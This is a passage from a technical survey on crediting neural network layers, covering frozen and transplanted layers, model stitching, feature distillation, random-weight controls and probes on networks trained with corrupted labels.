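Resetting did as well as freezing in one case and slightly better in the other three, by at most 0.7 points. In the same paper, Bandarkar and Peng also got better results from training every layer when they combined layers from a mathematics model and a language model. Accuracy in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu averaged 21.5 per cent if they had trained every layer first, and 20.4 per cent if they had frozen the layers they were going to discard. They suggest that training the extra weights helps the optimiser find better values for the rest, even when the changes to the extra weights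 are later discarded.

A drop in accuracy after freezing therefore does not prove that the finished network uses what the layer learned. In the encoder experiment, the low layers might have contributed by carrying useful features or by helping the layers above train better. Resetting the low layers after the CLM phase would help distinguish these two explanations, although 10 billion tokens of training may have changed the other layers too much for the reset to give a clear answer.

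### Why copying the low layers failed

Touchent and de la Clergerie also transplanted trained layers from the CLM model into the MLM model. They tested the resulting models on one task, DiaMED, by fitting a linear classifier to the frozen features with three seeds.

| Copied from the CLM model | F1 on DiaMED | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8% | 0% |
| Layers 0–7 | 31.9% | −12% |
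| Layers 8–14 | 35.3% | +35% |
| Layers 15–21 | 32.4% | −6% |
| All attention | 33.9% | +15% |
| All MLPs | 35.3% | +35% |
| Everything | 39.9% | 100% |

The low layers, which had seemed the most important during training, lowered the score. The three groups of layers changed the score by −0.9, +2.5 and −0.4 points, or +1.2 in total, while the whole CLM model scored 7.1 points higher. Most of the advantage therefore depends on the combination of parts, as factual recall did in the small language models.

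The researchers attribute the failure to co-adaptation, since the MLM model's middle and upper layers had trained with different layers below them. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, gives a geometric account of how such a mismatch can arise. Write a layer's features as a row of numbers h, and the weights that read them as a matrix W. For any rotation Q,

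(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW

because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. A network can therefore store completely different numbers at a layer and still compute the same output, provided that the next layer's weights compensate. Suppose, for example, that one network represents an input as (3, 1) and reads off the first number, while another represents it as (1, 3) and reads off the second. Both return 3. If we copy the second network's features into the first, it reads off the first number and returns 1. Nothing is wrong with the copied features, but the layers above them expect a different order.

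The two encoders started from the same checkpoint, so they would not have differed by an arbitrary rotation, but each had trained for 11 billion tokens after separating. Transplants can work when models have trained separately for less time. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on about 30,000 to 40,000 examples, some copies on mathematics in English and others on general instructions in another language. They then replaced the top and bottom layers of a mathematics model with those of a language model, without further training. Across four languages, the combined models beat the separate ones on mathematics by about 10 per cent on average.

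Bandarkar and colleagues also built a buffer between the two sets of layers by averaging the weights near each join, but it did not help significantly. They think the features were still similar enough after the short fine-tuning to fit together without a buffer, and expect longer training to make one necessary.

Similar features do not guarantee success either. Han made 135 grafts between a small language model and altered copies of it, and counted a graft as successful if perplexity less than doubled. About 64 per cent succeeded. Grafts with dissimilar features almost always failed, but some with a CKA similarity close to 1 failed too, particularly near the output, where few layers remain to compensate for small errors. Han did not test grafts between independently trained models, which may behave differently.

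A failed transplant is weak evidence that the layers lack useful information. Touchent and de la Clergerie used a linear classifier on frozen features, which gave the surrounding layers no chance to adjust. In the 2014 experiments by Yosinski and colleagues, fine-tuning the whole network avoided the drop in performance. Brief MLM training after the encoder transplant would show whether the rest of the network can learn to benefit from the low layers.

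### Same pretraining loss, different generalisation

Moving features by training rather than by copying weights avoids some of these problems. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used this method to find out why models that look equally good after pretraining generalise differently after fine-tuning.

The researchers trained small six-layer transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, without its coordinates, so a model had to work out the map from the statements. They then fine-tuned the models on a new task, finding the signed angle between two line segments connecting pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning example, all four cities came either from the Americas or from the rest of the world. The out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups. An answer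 counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

The 278 models differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of the pretraining data. Their final pretraining losses fell within a 5 per cent band, but their accuracy on mixed groups after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. A model that always gave the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park treat any score up to 0.205 as no real generalisation, because models whose pretraining had never connected the two groups could score up to 0.20. By this standard, 216 of the 278 models did not generalise.

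Low pretraining loss was a poor predictor of success. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only 2 were among the 15 that scored 0.30 or more, about as many as if the 27 had been chosen at random. Accuracy on new examples from the fine-tuning distribution was not a much better predictor, since the median model reached 0.89 on them. When the researchers fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in generalisation.

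Neither the starting weights nor the data order, both set by the seed, explains the result alone. The researchers paired each of ten models' starting weights with the data orders of the other nine models and pretrained all 90 combinations. A model's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights.

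### Supplying the right map

Yang and Park tested whether better features would be sufficient by giving some models the cities' true locations. A trainable linear layer turned each city's coordinates into a vector, which they added to the model's features at every layer after the first, during both pretraining and fine-tuning.

| Added to the features | Accuracy within groups | Accuracy on mixed groups |
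|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Coordinates shuffled between cities | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| True coordinates | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The shuffled coordinates served as a control. They gave every city its own consistent label, which could have helped by itself, but the map they formed was wrong. They brought no improvement, so the gain must come from the correct geometry.

The experiment shows that correct features are sufficient when they are always available. It is less informative about repairing a model, because the coordinates remained as an extra input. When the researchers removed them at test time, accuracy fell to chance or below, so the model had relied on the supplied coordinates and had not learned a map of its own. The models in this experiment also came from a separate version of the setup, with somewhat different pretraining tasks and settings, so 0.90 is not an exact ceiling for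 the other 278.

### Copying features or copying behaviour

Yang and Park next tried to move a learned map from a model that generalised well, the teacher, into two that did not. They trained each recipient on ordinary pretraining text while penalising the distance between its layer-5 features and the teacher's:

L(θ) = ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

Here h₅(x; θ) is the list of features that a model with weights θ computes at layer 5 for input x. They then fine-tuned the recipient on angles with the penalty still active. For comparison, they used behaviour distillation, which trains the recipient to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the same text.

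| Treatment | Recipient A | Recipient B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Behaviour distillation | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Feature distillation before fine-tuning only | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| The same, then a penalty for leaving the newly acquired features | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Feature distillation before and during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

After behaviour distillation, the recipients chose the same most likely token as the teacher 83 to 84 per cent of the time, up from 81. But they did not generalise better after fine-tuning, and weighting the behaviour loss five times as heavily raised generalisation only to about 0.10 or 0.11. The knowledge that mattered for the new task was in the features and had little effect on the old predictions.

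The middle rows of the table show that installing the teacher's features and then fine-tuning normally achieved little. In recipient A, accuracy rose to 0.20 and fell back to 0.13. The full gain needed the teacher's features as a target throughout fine-tuning, so the recipients depended on continued guidance and not simply on receiving a better map. Most of these comparisons were single runs, but the main result was repeated with a different teacher and eight recipients. Accuracy in seven of them rose from 0.07–0.15 to 0.27–0.35, and the eighth reached 0.20.

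Feature distillation could join two maps that pretraining had kept separate. Some models were pretrained without any statements relating a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. Training them on such statements afterward did not help, and none of 25 runs exceeded 0.205 accuracy on the angle task. With feature distillation from a model that had trained on both groups of cities together, accuracy reached 0.32.

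Han found a seemingly opposite result. He damaged a language model and trained it until its features had almost the same structure as the original's, with a CKA of about 0.99. Its perplexity was still 100 to 10,000 times worse. When he instead trained the damaged model to match the original's output probabilities, its perplexity came within about 1 per cent of the original's, though the features became no more alike.

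Han tested what the model could do immediately, which requires upper layers that can already use the features. Yang and Park instead tested what a model could learn next, and fine-tuning gave the upper layers time to adapt. Matching outputs is a good way to restore existing behaviour, but many different sets of features can produce the same outputs, and some are much better starting points for a new task. Han's geometry also implies that the teacher's exact numbers are an arbitrary target, since a rotated version would work equally well, but they can still be a good target if the layers above can adjust to them.

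### The penalty as a soft freeze

The same penalty can hold a model close to its own features. During fine-tuning, the total loss is then

L = L(task) + λ · average over x of ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_target)‖²

where θ_target is an earlier copy of the same model and λ sets the strength. With λ at zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. With a very large λ, the features at layer 5 can barely move, much as if the experimenter had frozen everything up to that point. In between, the penalty acts as a soft freeze. It restricts the features and leaves the weights free to change in any way that preserves them. In their main experiment, Yang and Park updated the target at regular intervals, so the penalty limited how fast the features could change more than how far they could go in the end.

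Under ordinary fine-tuning, most models fitted the training task whether or not they generalised. With the soft freeze, accuracy within groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed groups rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Models with poor features had apparently been fitting the task by changing those features, and could no longer do so. The weights support this explanation, because in ordinary fine-tuning they changed least in the models that generalised best, and the differences were in the layers up to the fifth.

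The soft freeze makes ordinary test accuracy a more useful warning sign. A model that struggles to learn a task without changing its features is unlikely to generalise, and experimenters can detect this without out-of-distribution data. The result also fits the earlier finding by Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues that training every layer can distort good features.

Holding features in place can preserve good features but cannot create them. With a fixed target of suitable strength, one strong model and one borderline model scored between 0.30 and 0.40, up from final scores of 0.10 to 0.23 under ordinary fine-tuning. Two weak models stayed near chance. A fixed target that was too strong hurt good models, probably because even good features need some adjustment.

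The researchers could not identify which property makes features good. Simple measurements of the learned map, such as how well a linear probe could recover the coordinates, barely correlated with generalisation. A probe for the angle, fitted before any fine-tuning, predicted it better, but the 27 models with the highest probe scores included only 7 of the 15 best.

### The test on Pythia

Yang and Park repeated feature distillation on Pythia, a family of public language models that includes sets of ten models that differ only in pretraining seed. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on facts such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. For 240 people, the training text also included questions about the person's country. They tested the models on the same question about the other 160, so the models had to combine two facts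 they had learned separately.

For the worst seed of the 160-million-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 0.222. A penalty that kept the model near its own features at layer 10 of 12 raised this to 0.256, and distillation from a stronger seed at the same layer raised it to 0.403. The last two figures are the fair comparison because both models trained under a penalty and differed only in the source of the target features. At layer 2, the stronger seed's features helped no more than the model's own.

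The larger model, with 410 million parameters, gave similar results. At layers 20 and 22 of 24, distillation raised one weak model from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and another from 0.370 to between 0.48 and 0.55. In 22 of 24 settings, every distillation run beat every run with the corresponding own-feature penalty. The researchers chose these layers and weaker penalties after distillation at layers 8 and 12, with stronger penalties, did no better than the control. The gains may therefore be somewhat smaller in a new test with the settings fixed in advance.

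Because both tasks have a known structure and a clear right answer, the researchers could supply a true map and know that the two-step questions were new. They could do neither with ordinary text. The Pythia models were pretrained on real text, but the facts and questions were invented, and 410 million parameters is small for a current language model. It is unknown whether the pretraining seed matters as much in larger models, which are too expensive to train many times.

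## When retraining works, how much credit do the frozen features deserve?

Frozen features deserve credit only for accuracy beyond what the retrained layers could reach using features that never learned the task. Flexible retrained layers can learn the task from the new data, so accuracy can be high even when the frozen features are weak. Retraining fewer layers reduces this risk, but even a single linear layer can fit a lot.

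### How much a linear head can fit

In 1965 the engineer Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a flat boundary can divide N points into two classes. His count assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that they have no coincidental alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane. Let D be the number of features plus one, for the head's constant term. The number of labellings that a linear head can reproduce without error is

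C(N, D) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to D − 1

The formula comes from adding one point at a time. Each labelling of the old points extends to at least one labelling of the larger set, and to two if a boundary that produces it can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts that point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one degree of freedom, so C(N + 1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D − 1).

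For four points in a plane, D is 3 and the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two put opposite corners of a four-sided figure in the same class and adjacent corners in different classes. When N is no larger than D, the sum includes every term and the count is 2ᴺ, so the head can reproduce any labelling.

A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, which makes D equal to 2,049.

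| Number of points | Share of labellings a linear head can fit |
|---|---|
| 200 | All |
| 2,049 | All |
| 4,098 | Half |
| 4,795 (the size of the Waterbirds training set) | Less than one in 10²⁰ |

The 200-point case also follows from school algebra. Fitting the points means solving 200 equations with more than 2,000 unknown weights, which is always possible for points in general position, with any labels and any number of classes.

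Perfect accuracy on the roughly 500 balanced images used to refit the Waterbirds head would therefore be no evidence about the features, because the head could fit random labels equally well. A head fitted to random labels would score no better than chance on new images, so only held-out accuracy is informative.

Real features can be far from general position. After neural collapse, they vary appreciably in only about as many directions as there are classes, so fitting arbitrary labels may require very large weights. An experimenter can test whether the head can fit arbitrary labels in a particular case by shuffling the retraining labels and refitting it.

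### Features that never learned anything

A good held-out score can still come from features that no training has shaped. A random layer scrambles an image but usually preserves most of the information in it, and the layers above may be able to unscramble it. The control is to freeze an untrained network of the same design and fit the same kind of head to the same data. The part of the score that depends on training the features is then

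A(trained features, new head) − A(random features, new head)

In the earlier invented example, the original network scored 70 per cent and a new head on its features scored 86. If the same head scored 50 per cent on random features, training the features would have contributed 36 points. If it scored 84, training them would have contributed only 2. The accounting of the gap assigns 16 points to the old head in both cases, even though in the second case the new head could have scored nearly as well without trained features.

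Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, showed that retraining can be badly misleading without this control. They froze the lower layers of an untrained ResNet-164, gave the upper layers new random weights and trained those. The retrained network could perform so well that the test failed to distinguish random lower layers from trained ones. When the cut is near the bottom, the more than one hundred layers above it form a powerful network on their own.

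The same researchers also trained some layers of a ResNet-18 on only 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the full 50,000. Accuracy came within 2 or 3 points of normal training. They took this as a sign that the frozen layers need less data than the others. But they don't describe a run with the same layers frozen at random weights, so the retrained layers may have compensated for poor frozen ones.

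### Stitching as a stricter test

Bansal and colleagues prefer stitching, which joins the lower part of one frozen network to the upper part of another through a small trained layer. Write r for the lower part under test, A for a trained network and A(top) for its upper layers. The stitching penalty is

penalty = min over s of L(A(top) ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A)

where L is the test error and s is the stitching layer. A penalty of zero or less means that r serves A's upper layers at least as well as A's own lower layers do.

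The stitching layer has to be weak, or it would learn the task itself. In convolutional networks it applies one linear map to the features at each position in the image and cannot combine features from different positions. In transformers it applies one linear map to each token. The layers above the stitching layer keep their old weights, so they cannot relearn the task to suit bad features.

Random lower layers fail this test when the join is deep in the network. At the first few layers, the penalty is low even for random weights, so those layers deserve little credit for a successful stitch. By contrast, joining two trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights added at most about 3 points of error at any layer. Replacing the lower layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with layers trained on 25,000 even improved it.

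Stitching also has an advantage over linear probes at early layers, where probes do poorly even if the features are good. With stitching, the features pass through the receiving network's upper layers, which are non-linear and already trained for the task.

### Why a successful stitch can mislead

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined every block of 16 small ResNets to every block of the others, whereas Bansal and colleagues had joined only matching layers. A late layer could feed almost any earlier layer of the receiving network with high accuracy, even one near the input that normally processes simple patterns. They had expected a layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps its neighbours.

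They offer two explanations. Late layers may hold enough information for the receiving network, either because they keep far more detail than people assume or because the receiver needs only the class, which late layers certainly hold. Alternatively, the stitching layer may "hack" the receiver by producing features that are unlike its normal input but still lead to the right answer. To decide between these, they measured how far the stitched features were from the receiver's normal input. The distances were usually larger than those of a stitching layer trained to imitate that input, but not by enough to show which explanation is right.

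Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence of hacking. They joined layers within the same network, where each layer should fit itself best, and counted how often it did. They compared two ways of training the stitching layer. Task training adjusts it until the joined network classifies well. Direct matching ignores the labels and minimises the average distance

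‖s(r(x)) − a(x)‖

between the stitched features and the features a(x) that the receiver would normally have at that point.

| How often a layer's best match was correct | ResNet-18 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, task training | 63.8% | 24.2% |
| Same network, direct matching | 100% | 100% |
| Different starting weights, task training | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Different starting weights, direct matching | 66.4% | 11.9% |
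| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task training failed even within a single network, although the stitching layer started from the direct match. When a layer is joined to itself, that match leaves the features unchanged. Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to recognise abnormal features. In most cases, the detectors separated task-trained stitched features from normal ones almost perfectly. Direct matching produced normal-looking features whenever the joined network performed well. But between separately trained transformers, it identified the matching layer barely more often than chance.

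These objections weaken the claim that two layers are similar more than the narrower claim that the frozen features contain what the task requires, because a stitching layer can only pass on what those features hold. Balogh and Jelasity also accept a failed stitch as evidence that two layers are not interchangeable. The comparison with random features also holds, because stitching from them mostly failed even though the stitching layer was equally able to hack the receiver.

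### Attempts to repair stitching

Direct matching may be too strict, because it penalises differences that the upper layers would ignore. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) compromise by training the stitching layer so that the features match at every layer from the join up to the one before the output. They divide the error at each layer by the size of the normal features there.

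Their other proposal addresses a failure reported by Smith and colleagues in 2025: networks trained to use different visual cues could still be stitched together well. For example, the lower network might recognise objects by colour and the upper one by shape. If both cues identify the class in ordinary photographs, the stitching layer can translate one cue into the other, and the networks look alike.

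To test whether two networks use the same cues, Athanasiadis and colleagues start with an image of random noise and adjust it until the lower network's features nearly match those it produces for a real photograph. They train the stitching layer on such images, using the receiving network's response to each image as the target. If the receiving network uses the same cues as the lower one, it will respond to the altered image much as it does to the photograph, so the stitching layer will learn a mapping that also works on ordinary images. If it uses shape instead, it will not detect an object in the altered image, and the learned mapping will fail on ordinary images.

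With this test, the researchers no longer found networks that relied on different cues to be highly similar. They also found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes) were less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

### Transformers with random parts

Transformers can also compensate for parts that never learn. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze different components at their random starting weights and trained everything else. They froze the query and key weights, which determine which positions each token attends to, in one model and the MLPs in another. In a third, they replaced attention with a fixed random mixing of positions that was the same for every input.

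The table gives log perplexity (lower is better) on two collections of text, and accuracy on two artificial tasks. In the retrieval task, the model had to find the value paired with a given key in a list of up to 30 pairs. In the memory task, a small model had to memorise 262,144 random pairs.

| Model | Wikipedia | Educational web pages | Retrieval | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trained | 2.78 | 3.05 | 100% | 100% |
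| Random queries and keys | 3.07 | 3.16 | 97.0% | 69% |
| Random MLPs | – | – | 100% | 19% |
| Fixed random mixing | 3.73 | 4.08 | 11.2% | 67% |

Dong and colleagues describe the model with random queries and keys as competitive. Its perplexity was about 34 per cent higher than the fully trained model's on Wikipedia and 12 per cent higher on web pages, if the paper's logarithms are natural. That is a real loss, but a small one for a model that never learned the weights that direct its attention.

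A component's behaviour can still change after its weights are frozen, because training other layers can change its inputs. The model could still learn where to attend because its trained layers can produce features that even random query and key weights turn into useful attention patterns. When the attention pattern itself was fixed, training those layers couldn't change where the model attended, and retrieval collapsed.

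The ranking is different on the memory task, where the model with random MLPs did worst. This is partly because freezing the MLPs halved the number of trainable weights. But the model also stored less in each trainable weight, 1.13 bits compared with 2.98 in the full model, so having fewer trainable weights does not fully explain its poor result.

### The same component on three tasks

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, made a similar comparison with one-layer transformers on three small tasks: adding 7 to a three-digit number, adding two numbers modulo 113, and counting how often each symbol occurred in a list of ten. They froze the MLP or the attention at random weights before training. Separately, they trained complete models and then removed one component by zeroing its output. The table gives averages over five runs for models with an ordinary MLP.

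| Task | Random MLP, frozen | MLP removed after training | Random attention, frozen | Attention removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 7 | 100% | 11.9% | 100% | 32.3% |
| Modular addition | 3.9% | 1.3% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Counting | 96.6% | 11.5% | 98.3% | 19.2% |

The experiment suggests that the MLP hardly needs to learn for counting, but that almost everything depends on it for modular addition. The researchers attribute the difference to the non-linear calculation that modular addition requires, which attention cannot perform alone. Complete models averaged only 67 or 80 per cent on modular addition, depending on the activation function, because some runs never found the solution in the time allowed, but these averages are still far above the score of 3.9.

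Removing a component and freezing it at random weights test different things. Removing the MLP from the finished model cut its accuracy at adding 7 to 11.9 per cent, so the model relied heavily on it. But another model learned the task perfectly with its MLP frozen at random weights. A finished network can therefore depend on a trained component even though it could have learned the task without training that component.

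The result can also depend on which random weights are drawn. With a gated MLP, which multiplies two sets of features together, the frozen version averaged 58.5 per cent on modular addition, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points. A single random control could therefore have scored near zero or near 100 per cent. Smithline and Mascioli suggest that some random draws happen to give attention features it can use.

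### Networks that memorised wrong labels

Networks can fit training data in which most labels are wrong, but they then classify new, correctly labelled images poorly. Alain and Bengio avoided probing such networks because they expected the measurements to be "entirely meaningless". Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, probed them and found that predictions made from their features were often much more accurate than the networks' own.

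The researchers replaced each training label, with probability p, by a class drawn at random. Some replacements match the true class by chance, so with ten classes and p = 0.8, 72 per cent of the labels are wrong. They trained networks on these data, mostly to 99 or 100 per cent training accuracy, and built a probe from the features and the same corrupted labels. For each class, the probe finds the directions that account for 99 per cent of the variation among the features of images with that label. It assigns a new image to the class whose directions lie at the smallest angle to the image's features.

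The table gives the largest gain in test accuracy over the network itself, as a percentage of the network's accuracy. A gain of 100 per cent means that accuracy doubled.

| Network and images | Probe built from corrupted labels | Probe built from true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 160% | 198% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 189% | 212% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 65% | 338% |
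| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 119% | 229% |

These are the best results for each network, and relative gains look large when the starting accuracy is low. The first column is better for judging the features, because the probe had no label information that the network lacked. When the probe is trained on true labels, part of the gain comes from those labels. On CIFAR-100 they may account for most of the gain, although the two maxima may come from different levels of corruption.

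The features do not deserve all the credit even for the first column. With ten equally common classes and p = 0.8, 28 per cent of the images labelled "cat" are cats, and 8 per cent come from each of the other nine classes. A probe that summarises thousands of images per class can average out many of these errors and still pick out the cats, whereas the network learned to reproduce every label separately. The probe probably gains some accuracy from this difference in how it uses the labels.

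Logistic regression's weaker results, described earlier, support this explanation, because that probe also learns from individual corrupted labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest the same explanation, but as speculation.

They also ran the reverse experiment, training networks on correct labels and then building probes from corrupted labels. Some of these probes closely reproduced the corrupted labels. The same features can therefore support both good generalisation and memorisation, depending on the labels used to train the new head.

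### Probes on untrained networks

In a follow-up study, Ketha and Ramaswamy applied their probes throughout training, starting from the random initial weights. At that point the networks' own accuracy was at chance, but the angle-based probe already scored well above chance.

In most networks, the probe and the network gained accuracy together over the first few epochs. The network then began to fit the wrong labels and lost accuracy, while the probe on the best layers lost less. This suggests that the layers learned something useful early and kept much of it.

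In ResNet-18, by contrast, at high levels of corruption, probes on the first two measured layers of the untrained network beat the best accuracy the network reached during training. In the first of these layers, the probe's score stayed almost flat throughout training. Training had added little there that the probe could use, so the probe's large gain over the finished network is poor evidence of learned features in that layer.

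Both layers produce 16,384 numbers for an image that contains 3,072. The probe may do well because a random layer spreads the image over many more dimensions, where classes are easier to separate. In most of the networks, this probe did best on the layers with the most dimensions.

### Linear and quadratic probes

The angle-based probe is more flexible than it looks. If p₁ to pₖ are the directions for a class, it chooses the class with the highest value of

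(z · p₁)² + … + (z · pₖ)²

where z is the list of features. The squares make it a quadratic classifier. To see what information a linear layer could use, Ketha and Ramaswamy built a linear version with one direction v per class, which chooses the class with the highest value of z · v.

Squaring lets the probe ignore signs. In an invented example, one class has features (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and another has (0, 3) and (0, −3). The quadratic probe uses the horizontal direction for the first class and the vertical one for the second, so every example scores 9 for its own class and 0 for the other. No linear probe can separate the two classes, since this is the four-point labelling that Cover's count rules out.

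A linear probe on a layer with 16,384 features has 16,384 weights per class. A general quadratic formula would have about 134 million, although the quadratic probe is restricted to sums of squares along the directions it finds. The quadratic probe does not always do better in high dimensions, since in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the linear probe did better in the largest layer tested, which had 1,024 features.

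The two probes also differ in how much their results tell us about training. Ketha and Ramaswamy compared the best layer of each trained network with that of its untrained version. At low corruption, training improved both probes' results on every network. At higher corruption, the quadratic probe scored better on the untrained network in four cases, and the linear probe did so in one.

| Network and images | Corruption | Probe that did better on the untrained network |
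|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 60% | Quadratic |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 80% | Quadratic and linear |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 80% | Quadratic |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 80% | Quadratic |

In three cases, the linear probe did better with the trained network's features, but the quadratic probe did better with the untrained network's. Whether training improved the features therefore depends on what will use them.

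### Moving the probe into the network

Copying the linear probe into the last layer improved most of the networks but not ResNet-18. In that network, no probe on the later layers did better than the network itself. The good probe results came from the first layers, whose features a new last layer cannot use directly.

The edited networks also stopped reproducing most of the wrong labels. In the examples that Ketha and Ramaswamy checked, accuracy on the corrupted training set was close to the share of labels that were correct. A network that always predicted the true class would score exactly that share, which is 28 per cent with ten classes and p = 0.8. The edit therefore replaced memorised answers with mostly correct ones, without using any clean labels.

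When the researchers edited networks after 40 epochs and trained them for another 60 on the corrupted data, accuracy usually fell again after the initial improvement, though often not as far as without the edit. One fully connected network on CIFAR-10, at 80 per cent corruption, ended up less accurate than it would have been without the edit.

Stitching gives further evidence that the lower layers learn useful features even when some of the labels are wrong. Bansal and colleagues trained networks with 10 or 50 per cent random labels, then joined their lower layers to the upper layers of a network trained on correct labels. The first half of the layers worked as well as the correctly trained network's own, but this failed when the labels were entirely random. *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* also reports that memorisation occurs mainly in the deeper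 layers and affects the early ones very little.

Gupta, Saha and Rai found more room for improvement in the early layers (*Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, 2026). Removing the effects of label noise from those layers greatly reduced memorisation and improved generalisation. So early layers can be good enough for a clean network to use and still contribute to the noisy network's errors.

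### Controls for assigning credit

The same-task control measures the harm done by the cut. Comparing the frozen features with features that were only pretrained shows what later training added. Comparing them with random features shows what training added overall, but only if the random network is a fair comparison.

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) illustrates both the value and the difficulty of such comparisons. Bektursun froze a layer from Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model, and trained small components around it to control a simulated robot moving cubes. The average success rate was 60.2 per cent with the pretrained layer, compared with 0.9 per cent with the same layer using random weights.

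Gemma does not scale its attention scores in the standard way, which could have made the random version fail for reasons unrelated to pretraining. Bektursun therefore also tested a random layer with standard scaling, which scored zero in its one run. The pretrained average came from only three runs, two of which reached peaks of 96 and 88 per cent while the third collapsed to zero. The large gap suggests that pretraining deserves some credit, but these results are not enough to estimate precisely how much.

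Comparison with a separate network that has at least as many trainable weights can test whether the trainable parts could have solved the task without the frozen ones. On a task of recalling paired items, Bektursun's frozen Gemma layers with 113,000 trainable weights made errors on 5 per cent of the bits. A separate transformer with 6.4 million weights, trained from random values, made errors on 44 per cent, close to guessing. On some other tasks, including copying, the separate transformer did as well or better, so the frozen layers deserve less credit there. This comparison is incomplete because the frozen layers contained 2.9 billion weights, far more than the separate transformer. A random network of the same width partly addresses this difference. On the copying task, it made errors on 28 to 31 per cent of the bits, compared with 18 per cent for Gemma.

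Using several types of probe guards against mistaking a property of the probe for a property of the features. Ketha and Ramaswamy tried five standard probes on their memorised networks, including nearest neighbours and distance to the class average. Many reached similar overall accuracy, so the improvement did not depend on the probe they had designed. An experimenter who wants to know what the next layer could use should give most weight to linear probes and also run each probe on the raw input.

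Refitting the head on the original training data tests whether an improvement comes from using the old information better or from adding new information. In the networks that had memorised corrupted labels, a new head succeeded with those same labels, so the improvement cannot have come from better labels. In the experiments with misleading backgrounds, however, much of the improvement came from the balanced data.

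An experimenter who also chooses the layer or the type of probe needs to split the held-out data again, making the choice on one set and reporting accuracy on the other. Ketha and Ramaswamy picked each network's best layer by its test accuracy, which tends to inflate the result. For a fair comparison, the same procedure should be used for trained and random features, with the layer chosen separately for each because the best one may differ.

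## Does the layer that can be repaired cause the failure?

Retraining a layer can fix a failure that began in another layer, because the retrained layer may learn to compensate for the bad values it receives. People who call a layer responsible for a failure could mean any of these:

- Sensitivity: the layer's values change most when the data change.
- Causality: restoring the layer's normal values restores the right answer.
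- Repair: training the layer makes the model work on the new data.

Freeze-and-retrain experiments, including surgical fine-tuning, measure only repair.

### A later layer that compensates

Suppose a three-layer network should return 6x for any input x. Layer 1 multiplies its input by 1, layer 2 by 2 and layer 3 by 3. Layer 3 also adds a constant, which starts at 0. On data from a new source, a fault in layer 1 makes that layer's output 1 too high. The experimenter can retrain the multiplier in layer 1 or layer 2, or the constant in layer 3. The table shows what happens to an input of 4.

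| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal value | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Value with the fault | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Change | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Final answer after restoring this layer's value | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Does retraining this layer fix every input? | No | No | Yes |

Layer 1 caused the failure, since it is the only layer that receives a correct value and passes on a wrong one. But the values change most in layer 3, and only retraining layer 3 repairs the network. With a constant of −6 in layer 3, the network returns 3 × 2(x + 1) − 6 = 6x. Retraining layer 1 or 2 fails because no multiplier can cancel an added constant for every input. Restoring the normal value works at any layer, because every layer lies on the path from the fault to the answer.

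Restoring a component can even recover a network's accuracy when the network does not need that component in normal use. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), restoring the keys and values in a transformer's second attention layer was enough to recover its accuracy on a copying task, although in normal use the first attention layer had already supplied the answer.

### Three rankings for typing errors

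Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, compared all three measures in five language models, with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, that solve school mathematics problems. They corrupted the problems in six ways, including typing errors, scanning errors and swaps between similar-sounding words.

For sensitivity, they averaged each layer's features over the text and compared the clean and corrupted versions:

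S(ℓ) = 1 − cos(h_clean(ℓ), h_corrupted(ℓ))

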